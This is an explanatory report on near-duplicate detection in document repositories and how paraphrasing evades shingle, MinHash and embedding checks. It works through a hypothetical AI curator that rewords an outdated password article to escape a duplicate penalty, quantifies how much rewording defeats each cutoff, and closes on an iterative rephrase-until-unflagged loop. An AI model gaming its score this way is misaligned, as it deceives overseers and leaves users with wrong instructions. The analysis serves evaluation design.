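# Paraphrasing to evade near-duplicate detection in document repositories

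## Duplicate documents and the agents that maintain repositories

A document repository is a shared store of written pages, such as a company's help articles, a software project's manuals or a team's wiki. Repositories collect duplicates because people write a new page without finding the old one, or copy a page and change a few lines. Software can find many of these duplicates by comparing their words or a numerical summary of the words. Rewording a document can therefore lower its measured similarity to another, even when the two still have the same content. Plagiarists and web spammers have long relied on this. AI agents (language models that act through software tools) could now do the same, since researchers and companies have begun using them to maintain repositories.

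In this example, a company has two support articles on resetting a password. According to the older one, staff should click "Forgot password" on the sign-in page, and the link in the email works for 24 hours. Only the older article includes the instruction that staff without a company mailbox must ring the help desk. The company later cut the life of the link to one hour, and somebody wrote a second article with the new figure and mostly the same wording instead of correcting the first. An AI agent called a curator maintains the repository. It can add, edit, merge, link and delete documents, and the company gives it a better score when a similarity check flags fewer pairs as duplicates.

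A careful editor would replace the two old articles with one that gives the one-hour limit and the help-desk line, which would remove the flagged pair. But the curator could instead reword the older article and leave its 24-hour limit in place. If the new wording is different enough, this also removes the flagged pair and improves the score by the same amount, but someone locked out the next morning may still find the wrong article.

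### Kinds of duplicate

Four relations between documents are easy to confuse. The table illustrates each one using two sentences from the older password article: "Click Forgot password on the sign-in page. The link in the email works for 24 hours."

| Relation | Text of the other document |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Click Forgot password on the sign-in page. The link in the email works for 24 hours. |
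| Near-duplicate | Click Forgot password on the sign-in page. The link in the email works for one hour. |
| Reworded duplicate | Can't remember your login? Choose the recovery option when you sign in, then open our message within a day. |
| Same topic only | Passwords need at least 12 characters, and staff must change them twice a year. |

Near-duplicates differ only slightly in their text. A reworded duplicate has the same content as another document but in different words. It can arise innocently, as when two support workers solve the same problem on different days and write it up differently. Documents that only share a topic are not a problem, and a repository needs all of them.

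The threshold for near-duplication is a matter of convention. Luciv, Koznov and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Near Duplicates in Software Documentation*, limit the passages that vary to 15% of the length of the passages that match. Their example is a sentence about a network service that occurs five times in a manual, each time with a different port number. They concede that the fixed limit misses some significant cases, mainly short ones of 10 to 20 words, where a single changed phrase is already a large share of the text. A small difference can also be important, as in the password pair, where one figure determines whether the link still works.

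Matching words are also an unreliable sign that two entries cover the same subject. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a project in which a language model writes an encyclopedia. The project had to treat "Deutschland" and "Germany" as one subject, and Apple the company and apple the fruit as two.

### Why organisations want fewer of them

Two copies of a document take more work to maintain than one because somebody has to make every change twice. When they forget, readers find conflicting versions and can't tell which to trust. Luciv and colleagues accept that some types of document call for repetition, but hold that duplicates still raise the cost of writing and maintenance.

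Duplicates also make search worse. In *Training a Knowledge Base*, Pan and Yu (2026) built a store whose search tool returns five documents per page, so a redundant document takes a place that a useful one could have had. Their standing instructions to the curator reflect the worry that duplicates "compete in search and bury each other". They added that constraint after preliminary runs in which a curator without it made a well-organised store five times larger. Each edit had looked constructive, but a separate reader agent's answers then fell by 17 points on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Those runs do not separate duplicates from other clutter, so the drop is better read as the effect of bloat in general.

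The amount of duplication in real documentation varies widely. Luciv and colleagues cite a study by Juergens and others of 28 industrial requirements specifications, the documents that set out what a piece of software must do. Duplicated passages covered 13.6% of a document on average, with a range from 0 to 71.6%. Juergens and his co-authors first removed false matches by hand. This step matters a good deal, because when Luciv and colleagues ran their own detector on the Linux kernel documentation, 1,191 of the 1,291 groups of repeated text it reported (92.3%) were false positives. Across their test documents, the detector typically picked up captions, page headers and scraps of the table of contents. Both studies counted repeated passages inside single documents, so they make it plausible that duplication is common in working documentation but don't show how many whole articles a typical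 help centre holds twice.

Some organisations already grade workers on whether their articles duplicate existing ones. In KCS, a method for running support knowledge bases, coaches review a sample of each worker's articles against six yes/no questions. The first is whether the article is unique, meaning that no earlier article has the same content. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.4* counts every failed check double, so across ten articles, or 60 checks, a worker with three failures scores 90% and one with six scores 80%. A coach should step in when the score is below 90%, and a worker who stays below 80% risks losing their role in the system. Organisations with more experience often weight the errors, so a duplicate counts more than a wordy article.

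A coach who read both password articles would fail the second one regardless of its wording, because the question is about content. Even so, the Consortium grew wary of the score and renamed the checklist, which it used to call an "Article Quality Index". *Article Quality Index (AQI) is now Content Standard Checklist* reports the members' view that the new name presents a tool for learning, "as opposed to a number on which to focus".

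### What a curator can do

The AI curators described in 2026 have much the same short list of actions. Pan and Yu's curator works on linked one-sentence documents and can search, read, add, edit, delete, link and unlink. It has no separate merge action, but when it tries to add a near-duplicate, the software merges it instead. *ByteRover* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2026) keeps knowledge as text files in folders and gives its agent five operations: add, update, "upsert" (update the entry if it exists, otherwise add it), merge and delete. A merge combines two entries and deletes the source. Every operation includes a stated reason, so people can later trace what happened to an entry.

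Some designs restrict who can write to the repository. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026), the agent that performs tasks can read the store but not change it. Only a separate curator, which runs after each task, can write to it. The curator checks whether a proposed record is supported, still valid and not redundant, then creates, updates, merges, narrows or deletes records, or makes no change. The records are short lessons for other agents rather than articles for people, so the design is only loosely comparable to a help centre.

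Other curators work on a schedule. In the wiki template from *Beyond Memory* (2026), an agent files new pages, repairs cross-references in both directions, and periodically checks for dead links, stale claims and orphans (pages that nothing links to). *Absorbing Complexity* (2026), on knowledge stores for financial agents, describes a maintenance cycle that looks for stale entries, missing links and entries to merge. The system makes low-risk fixes itself and queues high-impact changes for a person.

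The curator in Pan and Yu's main run rarely used its edit and delete actions. It made 307 additions and 284 calls that attached many links at once, but only 3 edits and 12 deletions. The store began as thousands of separate one-sentence facts, which left little to tidy, so the run is weak evidence about how a curator would treat a messy help centre.

The password pair also needs checking before it is merged. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes merging redundant entries from superseding an outdated one. For a merge, a language model judges the combined text under three prompts, which test whether the facts survive, whether future questions remain answerable, and whether anything is missing or contradictory. The combined text must also be at least 10% shorter than the originals together. An audit of 100 accepted merges found no losses, but merging under these rules shrank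 the store by only 1.42%.

Their second operation looks for an older and a newer entry that are close in meaning and also show signs of contradiction, since similarity alone shows only a shared topic. If the judge agrees that the newer entry replaces the older, the system marks the older one as retired but keeps it so that a person can restore it. Anand and colleagues had built and unit-tested this operation but had not finished evaluating it at realistic scale. Neither operation would be enough for the password articles, because the curator has to drop one of the time limits and keep the help-desk line. Retiring the older article would remove the help-desk line, and a merge that kept every statement would put both time limits on one page.

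It also has to know which time limit is right, and the text may not show this. Suresh and colleagues describe a curator that kept a rule naming a database table after a migration had removed the table. A curator with read-only access to the live database recorded the new name instead. The average benefit of this access was small on their main database test, where correct answers rose from 70% to 73%, well within the margin of error. Still, the equivalent check for a password article is simply to request a reset and see when the link expires.

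### The chain of checks

A language model cannot reread a whole repository each time a document arrives, at least not cheaply. Designers therefore put quick checks first. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, set out a full chain for the memory of a personal assistant:

1. The system computes a hash of the new text, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts and changes completely if one character changes. If the fingerprint is already on file, the system rejects the text as a duplicate.
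2. Otherwise it turns the text into an embedding, a vector placed so that texts with similar meaning lie close together, and looks for the single nearest stored item within a set distance.
3. If it finds one, a language model reads both and decides whether to skip the new item, replace the old one or merge the two. Merged records keep pointers to their origins.

If no stored item lies within the distance, the system stores the new text and no model ever compares it with anything.

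The other systems vary the middle step. Pan and Yu take the three nearest documents and call a model when the cosine similarity (a score of likeness between two embeddings) exceeds 0.90. *LLMpedia* uses the same cutoff and gives its model roughly the first 30 words of each article. In *PlugMem* (2026), a memory module for agents, the model receives the closest item above a cutoff, writes the combined entry and selects which originals to switch off. Of 3,413 items, 477 triggered a merge with the cutoff at 0.6 and 171 with the cutoff at 0.7. Systems that process large text collections often compare overlapping runs of words, called shingles, at this stage instead of embeddings.

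In Pan and Yu's run, the model that made the final check examined 45 candidates from the vector search and merged 8, rejecting more than four in five. This check can also fail without anyone noticing. An earlier version of their system limited the model's reply to four tokens (word fragments). The model used them all on reasoning and returned nothing, and the software treated the empty reply as "not a duplicate".

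In this chain, the password articles have different hashes because their figures differ. Their embeddings should be close together, so the model would process both articles and have a fair chance of detecting the conflict. But if somebody has reworded one of them enough to push its embedding past the cutoff, the model check never runs, and no other step examines the content.

### The duplicate penalty

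In all these systems the chain is a gate, which stops a document or sends it to be merged. A designer can also turn the check into a score. A duplicate penalty is a deduction from the curator's score for each pair of documents that a similarity check flags. If s(a, b) is the measured likeness of documents a and b, t the cutoff and λ the size of the deduction, then

penalty = λ × (number of pairs with s(a, b) ≥ t).

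Each pair of copies results in one deduction, so deductions grow faster than the number of copies. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n copies of an article, so two copies result in one deduction and four result in six.

The penalty is attractive because a computer can calculate it over thousands of documents without a human reader, and it changes as soon as the curator acts. But it measures how similar the texts are, while the organisation wants each fact kept once, in a place where people can find it and update it. The penalty is zero when the repository holds one correct password article. It is also zero when there are two articles in sufficiently different words, one of them wrong, or when the curator has deleted the correct article and left only the older one.

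Reward hacking is raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A curator penalized for duplicate documents would be doing this if it reworded them instead of merging them. Whether this is a practical danger depends on how much rewording lowers each similarity measure, and on whether the curator would come to prefer rewording to merging, which is harder.

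## Shingling and MinHash: how word overlap is measured and lost

Checks for near-duplicates in large collections usually count the runs of words that two documents share. Andrei Broder published the standard method in 1997, and the AltaVista search engine used it to drop repeated pages from its results. Builders of language models now use it to clean collections of hundreds of millions of web pages. The method rests on simple probability, so one can calculate that it tolerates very little rewording.

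### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

The software divides each document into shingles of k consecutive words. Each shingle starts one word later than the one before, so a document of n words has n − k + 1 of them. It stores the shingles as a set, so repeated shingles count once and their order doesn't matter. Shuffling the paragraphs of an article therefore leaves nearly all its shingles unchanged.

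The score for two documents is the Jaccard similarity of their sets, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for no shared shingles to 1 for identical sets.

The older password article contains the sentences "Click Forgot password on the sign-in page. The link in the email works for 24 hours." They have 16 words and therefore 12 five-word shingles. The version that ends "for one hour" also has 12. Because the changed words come at the end, only two shingles in each version include them, so the texts share 10 of 14 distinct shingles and J is 0.71.

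If the time limit stays the same and "page" becomes "screen" instead, five shingles change, because the word is in the middle of the text and five shingles contain it. The texts then share only 7 of 17 shingles, and J falls to 0.41. In general, changing one word changes k shingles, or fewer if the word is near either end of the document or close to another change. The score doesn't depend on what the word means, so here a harmless synonym lowers it more than a change to the one figure that matters.

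The fully reworded version, which begins "Can't remember your login?", shares no five-word shingle with the original and scores 0. Even at the level of single words, the two texts share only "the" and "in", or 2 words out of 31.

### MinHash signatures

Full sets of shingles take a lot of space to store and a lot of time to compare, so MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers called a signature. The software applies a hash function, which turns each of a document's shingles into an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest. It does this with m different hash functions, and the m minimums form the signature.

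This works because the chance that two documents have the same minimum is J. A random hash function is equally likely to give the smallest number to any of the distinct shingles in the two documents combined. The minimums match exactly when both documents contain the shingle with the smallest number, because a document without it has a larger minimum. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct shingles in the combined set, which is the definition of J. For the "24 hours" and "one hour" texts, it is 10 in 14.

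Each hash function is in effect one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability J. The share of matches among m functions is an unbiased estimate of J, with variance

J(1 − J)/m.

The variance is largest at J = 0.5, where the standard deviation is about 0.16 with 10 hashes, 0.05 with 100 and 0.005 with 9,000. A signature of 10 hashes is too short to reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.7. Using more hashes reduces this error, which is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but doesn't prevent J itself from falling when someone rewords a document.

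### Banding

Signatures make each comparison fast, but a large collection has too many pairs to compare. C4, a widely used collection of web text, has about 360 million documents, which form some 65 quadrillion pairs. Banding avoids nearly all of these comparisons. The software splits each signature into b bands of r hashes and files the document under the contents of each band. Two documents become a candidate pair only if all r hashes match in at least one band.

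A single band agrees with probability J^r. The chance that none of the b bands agrees is (1 − J^r)^b, so

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

Plotted against J, the chance that a pair becomes a candidate forms an S-shaped curve. Adding hashes to each band moves the steep part to the right, because more hashes must match at once, and adding bands moves it to the left. With 20 bands of 5 hashes, a pair has roughly a 64% chance of becoming a candidate at J = 0.55. When J is well below that, the software will almost certainly never compare the two documents.

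### What replacing words does to the score

Suppose an editor replaces a share p of a document's words at random. A shingle survives only if all k of its words survive, which has probability s = (1 − p)^k. If each version has N shingles, the two share about sN of them and have 2N − sN distinct ones together, so

J ≈ s/(2 − s).

With five-word shingles and 20 bands of 5 hashes, the figures are:

| Words replaced | Shingles that survive (s) | Jaccard similarity (J) | Chance of becoming a candidate |
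|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.006 |

In a 400-word article, the step from 88% to 23% is the difference between 20 changed words and 40.

The calculation assumes that the editor picks each word independently, that every new word creates shingles found nowhere else in the pair, that neither document repeats a shingle, and that the text is long enough for its ends not to matter. Real edits can produce a higher or lower J than this predicts. If the editor rewrites one continuous fifth of a 500-word document, J is about 0.65 instead of 0.20, because many of the changed words share the same shingles. If the editor changes exactly every fifth word, J is 0, since every run of five words then includes a changed one. The calculation also leaves out the insertions, deletions and moves that people make when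 they reword a text. The table therefore shows the rough size of the effect, and an editor who knew k could lower J further than the table shows with the same number of changes.

### How builders of training data set the method

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) describe a full version of the method in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They deduplicated four text collections, including C4, using five-word shingles and 9,000 hashes in 450 bands of 20. (They write b for the number of hashes in a band and r for the number of bands, the reverse of the notation above.) With these settings, a pair with J of exactly 0.8 has a 99.5% chance of becoming a candidate, while a pair at 0.63, where 5% of the words differ, has about a 4% chance.

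Candidates then go through two further checks. The software computes the actual Jaccard similarity, and if this is above 0.8 it computes the edit similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance)/(length of the longer document).

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Calculating it can take time proportional to the square of the document's length, so it comes last. A pair counts as a duplicate only if its edit similarity is also above 0.8. Lee and colleagues also tried a stricter variant, with both cutoffs at 0.9 and 40 bands of 20.

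Rewording lowers the shingle score much more than edit similarity. If an editor replaces 10% of the words one for one, edit similarity falls to 0.90, but the shingle score falls to 0.42 because each replaced word changes up to five shingles. Shuffling paragraphs lowers edit similarity more, because the paragraphs keep their shingles but take many edits to put back in order.

The gap shows in a pair of C4 pages that Lee and colleagues print as an example near their edit-similarity cutoff. Both are stock text from a review site, and they differ in five places, with "unwavering" changed to "unshakable", for instance, and "speed" to "efficiency". Web spammers automate this kind of synonym swapping. Counting the words as printed, it takes 11 edits to turn one text into the other, so their edit similarity is 0.80. But they share only 31 of 72 distinct five-word shingles, so J is 0.43, far below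 the 0.8 that the Jaccard check requires.

A pair must pass both checks, and both come after banding, so edit similarity, the more forgiving measure, can remove pairs from the list but can't restore those that the shingles failed to match. The cutoff is therefore easy to get under. In a 400-word article, nine single-word changes at least five words apart destroy 45 of the 396 shingles and bring J to just under 0.80. Edit similarity is still 0.98, and a reader would hardly notice the changes.

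None of this mattered much for Lee and colleagues' purpose. They found near-duplicates in 3.04% of the training documents in C4, 13.63% in a collection of news pages and 0.39% in English Wikipedia. The largest cluster in C4 had 250,933 members. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated from templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. Nobody had written those pages to get past a filter. Thoroughly reworded pages would be missing from these counts, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common such pages are.

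They also ran a search for exact copying, which removes any passage of 50 tokens that occurs word for word elsewhere in the collection. This finds a copied paragraph inside an otherwise different document, even when the overall Jaccard similarity is low. The two methods overlap a good deal, since 77% of the C4 documents that MinHash removed contain at least one such passage. Rewording evades the exact search even more easily than MinHash, because one change in every 50 tokens is enough.

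Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, applied the same approach to a much larger web collection, again with five-word shingles and 9,000 hashes. They praise MinHash for finding templated documents, such as licences in which only the names differ. They also report that less aggressive settings, such as the 10 hashes used for The Pile, an earlier collection, removed fewer duplicates and led to worse models.

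Penedo and colleagues describe the split as 20 buckets of 450 hashes. Taken literally, this would require all 450 hashes in a bucket to match, and only pairs with J above about 0.99 would have a good chance of becoming candidates. They were aiming for strict removal and cite the earlier work as their model, so they probably transposed the two numbers. Depending on how they are split, the same 9,000 hashes can pick up pairs at 0.75 or miss pairs at 0.95, and a user of the finished check would rarely see these settings.

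### Looser settings and their cost

A designer can catch more rewording by shortening the shingles. Replacing 20% of the words leaves J at 0.47 with two-word shingles and 0.67 with single words, instead of 0.20. But unrelated documents also share many short runs, such as "in the" or "click on". Lee and colleagues found that runs of fewer than 10 tokens commonly recur within a collection, but they found no false positives when they manually inspected 25-token matches. Help articles have more stock phrases than most text, so unrelated ones would have a higher J. The designer would have to raise the cutoff to compensate, and would then miss some of the rewording that shorter shingles catch.

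Character shingles work similarly. If words average five letters, a run of five characters touches one or two words, so changing a word alters a smaller share of these shingles than of five-word shingles. Replacing 5, 10 or 20% of the words leaves J at roughly 0.86, 0.75 or 0.56. Small changes of form also lower J only slightly, because "click" and "clicking" share most of their characters. The drawback is again overlap by chance, since English has a limited number of common five-character runs and two long articles on unrelated subjects will share a fair number of them.

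SimHash is a different kind of fingerprint, which Google reported using in its web crawler in 2007. It hashes each word or shingle to a string of, say, 64 bits. For each bit position, it adds one for every item with a 1 there and subtracts one for every item with a 0. The fingerprint has a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere. Similar documents share most of their items, so most of their totals have the same sign and their fingerprints differ in few bits. The fingerprints of two unrelated documents differ in about 32 of the 64 bits.

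SimHash is attractive because its 64 bits take only 8 bytes, while a MinHash signature takes hundreds or thousands. But it still depends on the words. If the items are five-word shingles, replacing 5% of the words flips about 14 bits on average. If the items are single words, it flips about 6, but unrelated documents then get more similar fingerprints because they share common words. Accepting a difference of 14 bits would catch more rewording but also match many pairs of largely unrelated documents.

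The last option is to loosen the bands by splitting the same 100 hashes into 50 bands of 2 instead of 20 bands of 5. A pair with 20% of its words replaced then has an 86% chance of becoming a candidate instead of 0.6%. But looser bands also produce more false candidates, and the number grows with the size of the repository. A repository of 10,000 articles has about 50 million pairs. If unrelated articles had J = 0.02 because of shared stock phrases, the tighter bands would produce about 3 false candidates and the looser ones about 990,000.

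Looser bands are also not enough on their own to catch the reworded pair. They pass it to the next check, but if that check requires a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, it rejects the pair, whose similarity is 0.20. Looser bands only help if the next check can recognise the same content in different words. A language model might be able to, but the quick check was meant to avoid making 990,000 calls to one.

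### Measurements on real paraphrases

The model in the table replaces words at random. Sharma (2026), in *HaloMark*, measured what happens when software paraphrases whole passages. The paper describes a way to mark embeddings so that a user can verify where they came from. As part of this method, the producer stores a MinHash signature of the source text, with 64 hashes over five-character shingles. A verifier later compares the signature with the text that accompanies the embedding and accepts the text only if the estimated Jaccard similarity exceeds a threshold, normally 0.70.

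Sharma tested this on 200 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text for research on search engines. The mean Jaccard similarity was 0.863 after light edits, which replaced up to about 10% of the tokens, and 0.301 after paraphrasing. Sharma welcomes the drop because it reveals that somebody has altered the text, but it would cause a duplicate check with the same cutoff to miss the copy.

The figure for light edits is close to the rough estimate for character shingles when 5% of the words change. By the same calculation, 0.301 corresponds to replacing about 40% of the words, which would leave a five-word Jaccard similarity below 0.05. The five-word figure is an extrapolation, since Sharma did not use word shingles. Chance overlap between character runs also raises his figure, so the loss of shared wording may be greater.

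The experiment is small, with a single small model doing all the paraphrasing. The model had four attempts at each passage, and the result counts only the attempt that served the attacker best, so an ordinary single paraphrase might keep more of the wording. The reported acceptance rates also seem inconsistent, since one figure has the check rejecting 92% of the paraphrases and another has it accepting at most 0.5% of them at the same cutoff. The gap between the two means is wide enough that these problems don't change its direction, but the 0.301 figure may not hold for paraphrasing in general.

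Some trace of the original can remain even when the score is low. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could trace a reworded sentence to its source document. They took 10,000 documents from a collection of educational web pages and extracted 400 sentences of 20 to 50 words. They then had GPT-5.4 rewrite each sentence, with instructions to avoid direct plagiarism by changing the vocabulary and phrasing while keeping the exact meaning and details. Each search method ranked the documents by similarity to the rewritten sentence, and the researchers recorded how often the true source came first.

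| Method | Source ranked first |
|---|---|
| Exact four-word runs | 65.5% |
| SoftMatcha (earlier version) | 74.5% |
| BM25 | 82.8% |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 84.3% |
| SoftMatcha 2, rare words weighted | 85.8% |

BM25 is a standard search engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare ones. The two versions of SoftMatcha look for similar runs of words instead of identical ones. They represent each word as a vector, so "gold medal" partly matches "silver medal". The newer version also allows for inserted and missing words.

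Exact four-word runs do surprisingly well given how quickly shingles disappear, because a sentence that keeps its exact details usually keeps its names, figures and technical terms. One surviving run, such as "the Treaty of Utrecht", can be enough to rank the right document first. SoftMatcha 2 beats BM25 by 6 sentences out of 400, a difference that could be due to chance. BM25 beats exact runs by about 70 sentences, which is much less likely to be chance, so rare single words seem to survive rewording better than runs do.

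The test ranked documents without a cutoff, so the true source could succeed with a very low score as long as it scored higher than 9,999 other documents. A duplicate penalty applies only when the score reaches a fixed level, and a reworded article can fall far below that level while still being the closest match in the repository. The test also used single sentences, and GPT-5.4 was instructed to keep their exact details. A curator that rewords an article could also remove the distinctive terms, although a help article is much less useful without details such as button names.

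Yoneda and colleagues give some idea of how many false matches softer matching adds. They searched a very large training collection for questions from seven standard language-model benchmarks. Rephrased test questions are known to get past exact-overlap filters. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and soft matching flagged another 36. They read those 36 by hand and found 29 real matches and 7 false ones. Of the 29, 11 were the same question with different numbers, and the other 18 included changes as slight as an added comma. The method compares texts word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and a reworded article may contain many changes of that kind.

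## Embedding similarity: where the cutoff falls

A duplicate check that uses embeddings instead of word overlap can match "U.S." with "United States", and a help article with a rewritten copy that shares none of its five-word shingles. But the check still needs a similarity cutoff, and no cutoff cleanly separates reworded copies from different articles on the same topic.

### From a document to a score

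The software splits a document into tokens and feeds them to an encoder, a neural network that turns each token into a vector of several hundred numbers. A word's vector depends on the words around it, so "bank" gets different vectors in an article about loans and in one about rivers. The software then combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole document, usually by averaging them, and scales it to length 1.

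Developers train the encoder on pairs of texts so that it places texts with the same meaning closer together and other texts farther apart. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues started from an encoder already trained on over a billion sentence pairs.

The score for two documents with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

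The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1, so the cosine equals the numerator.

Some systems use the straight-line distance d between the vectors instead. For vectors of length 1, d² = 2 − 2cos(a, b), so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88.

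To find a document's nearest neighbours, the software can compute its cosine similarity to every stored document and keep the closest matches. This is practical even for large collections. Silcock and colleagues deduplicated 10 million newspaper articles on one graphics card in under 12 hours. Producing the embeddings took nearly nine hours and the exact comparisons about three. Hashing shingles took less than four hours in total. For still larger collections, the software can use approximate indexes, which search only the most promising regions and occasionally miss a neighbour.

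The check flags a pair of documents if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at or above the cutoff. If flagged pairs are penalized and the cutoff is 0.90, a curator who rewords a document until the score falls from 0.99 to 0.91 still receives the full penalty, but rewording it further, to 0.89, avoids the penalty entirely.

### What long documents lose

Many encoders read only the beginning of a document. The one Silcock and colleagues used stops after 512 tokens, roughly 380 English words. If somebody adds a new 400-word introduction to a copied article, the embedding contains nothing from the copied text. In 15 of the 50 missed duplicates they examined, one of the two articles lacked its opening paragraphs.

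Other encoders divide the document into chunks and average the results. Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023), in *RETSim*, describe a small encoder for near-duplicates that processes 512 characters at a time and averages the chunk vectors. This covers the whole text but dilutes its parts. Suppose somebody pastes a one-chunk article into a guide of four equal chunks, and any two chunks of the guide have a cosine of 0.5. The cosine between the article and the guide is then

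(1 + 3 × 0.5) / √(4 + 12 × 0.5) = 0.79,

although the guide contains every word of the article. Averaging also hides differences. Under the same assumption, two ten-chunk guides that differ in one entire chunk have a cosine of 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues found that MinHash detected more duplicates than their averaged embedding when one text was more than about 1.5 times as long as the other. Comparing the chunks separately solved much of this problem but produced many more matches. It found a match for 12.8% of the texts in an English Wikipedia collection, against 3.2% for the averaged embedding. Some of these would be articles that share a stock paragraph but are otherwise different, which nobody would want to merge.

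### How far rewording moves an embedding

Replacing a word lowers a shingle score by the same amount whatever the new word is. An encoder, however, gives "click" and "select" similar vectors in a set of instructions because it was trained on many sentences in which they mean the same thing. The other words keep roughly the same vectors, so the mean of the word vectors hardly changes.

Zhang and colleagues compared detection methods by altering texts at random and testing whether each method ranked the original first. They changed up to 25% of the words and characters, and up to 25% of the sentences and paragraphs. On English texts, MinHash ranked the original first 59% of the time, and Multilingual E5, a general-purpose encoder, did so 96% of the time. MinHash was at a disadvantage because it apparently had only 10 hashes, too few to rank close candidates. The edits were also insertions,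 deletions, substitutions and swaps, not paraphrases.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They trained language models on mathematics problems and gave more reward to solutions whose embeddings differed from those of other attempts. A model could cheat by rewording a familiar solution, so they checked whether this would work. They instructed DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, to reword 300 solutions to competition problems, keeping every step of the reasoning and changing only the language and notation. The reworded solutions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.834 to their originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem.

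Zhou and colleagues conclude that rewording moves a solution "only marginally", which understates the effect. An exact copy has a cosine similarity of 1. Rewording lowered the score by 0.166, and substituting a different solution lowered it by 0.319. Rewording therefore covered about half the distance from an exact copy to a different solution, even though the rewriter was not told to lower the score.

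With a cutoff of 0.80, a check would flag the average reworded pair. With a cutoff of 0.90, it would miss it. The paper gives only the means, so the shares of pairs on each side of a cutoff depend on an assumption about their spread. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation between 0.04 and 0.08, the results are roughly:

| Cutoff | Reworded pairs flagged | Different solutions flagged |
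|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 66–80% | 0.1–7% |
| 0.90 | 5–20% | under 0.5% |

Twenty articles on one subject form 190 pairs, so at the 0.80 cutoff, where 7% of pairs are falsely flagged, a repository could have about 13 false flags among them. Help articles could score quite differently from mathematics solutions, which share a problem statement and a lot of notation.

### Why the scores overlap

An embedding places documents on the same subject close together, whether or not one makes the other redundant. Holiday calendars for 2025 and 2026 may differ in only a few dates, but a repository may need both. "The link expires after use" and "the link does not expire after use" are nearly identical but have opposite meanings. Changing a number or adding "not" has little effect on the mean of the token vectors, so such pairs can easily score higher than a document and a thoroughly reworded copy of it.

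Flagging them is sometimes right. The two password articles from the first section should be flagged because they give conflicting time limits for the same link. But the cosine is equally high for a conflict that needs correcting and for two calendars that should both stay.

Silcock and colleagues examined 50 false positives from their best single encoder. In 48 of them, the articles covered the same news story but came from different reports. One pair described a fire in Colorado that killed seven people. One report gave the children's ages as "a few months old to 12 years" and the other as 13 months to 15 years. The annotators had mislabelled the remaining two pairs.

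Zhou and colleagues also provide some evidence of overlap. They had a language model judge whether pairs of solutions used the same mathematical approach. Among pairs sampled from the third with the highest cosines, it judged 77.2% to use the same approach and nearly a quarter to use different ones. Among pairs from the lowest third, it judged 90.6% to be different. These figures fit better with the claim that the embedding rarely makes similar solutions look distinct than with the paper's conclusion that it rarely makes distinct solutions look similar.

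### Cutoffs from different encoders

A cosine of 0.90 has no fixed meaning, because each encoder spreads texts out differently. Some put almost all English text within a narrow range of high scores. Zhang and colleagues tuned the cutoff for each encoder on two collections, one of old newspaper articles and one of scholarly abstracts:

| Encoder | Newspaper articles | Scholarly abstracts |
|---|---|---|
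| Multilingual USE | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| RETSim, whole document | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| RETSim, by chunk | 0.84 | 0.82 |

A pair of newspaper articles that scores 0.92 would count as a duplicate under Multilingual E5 but not under Multilingual USE. Pan and Yu use a cutoff of 0.90, as does *LLMpedia*, but their checks are equally strict only if their encoders score text similarly. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-4B, so their figures can't show how many reworded articles would get past 0.90 in a system with a different encoder. An organisation that changes its encoder also has to choose its cutoff again, or the curator's penalty will change even though no one has edited a document.

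*From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026), which covers reusing stored answers for similar questions, gives cutoffs of 0.88 for strict near-duplicates, 0.75 for texts with the same meaning and 0.60 for texts on related topics. It warns that such values depend on the data. They are reasonable starting points, but a designer still needs to test what each cutoff catches on a sample of human-labelled pairs from the repository.

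Comparing scores with each other avoids some of this difficulty. Zhou and colleagues rescaled the novelty scores within each group of solutions, so their reward needed no fixed cutoff. With their original encoder, the trained model solved 43.2% of one set of competition problems in at least one of 16 attempts. This fell to 39.7% with an OpenAI encoder and 27.0% without the novelty reward. They attribute the gap between the encoders to the OpenAI encoder's limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off the longest solutions, but they didn't test this separately.

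### Rephrased benchmark questions

The most detailed comparison of how these methods handle deliberate rewording comes from research on test contamination. Developers test language models on standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, and try to remove those questions from the training data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether reworded questions would escape removal.

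They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 rephrase a question without changing its meaning, then used a detector to compare the result with the original. If the detector flagged it, the model tried again, up to a set number of attempts. A curator that can see its duplicate penalty could use the same process on an article.

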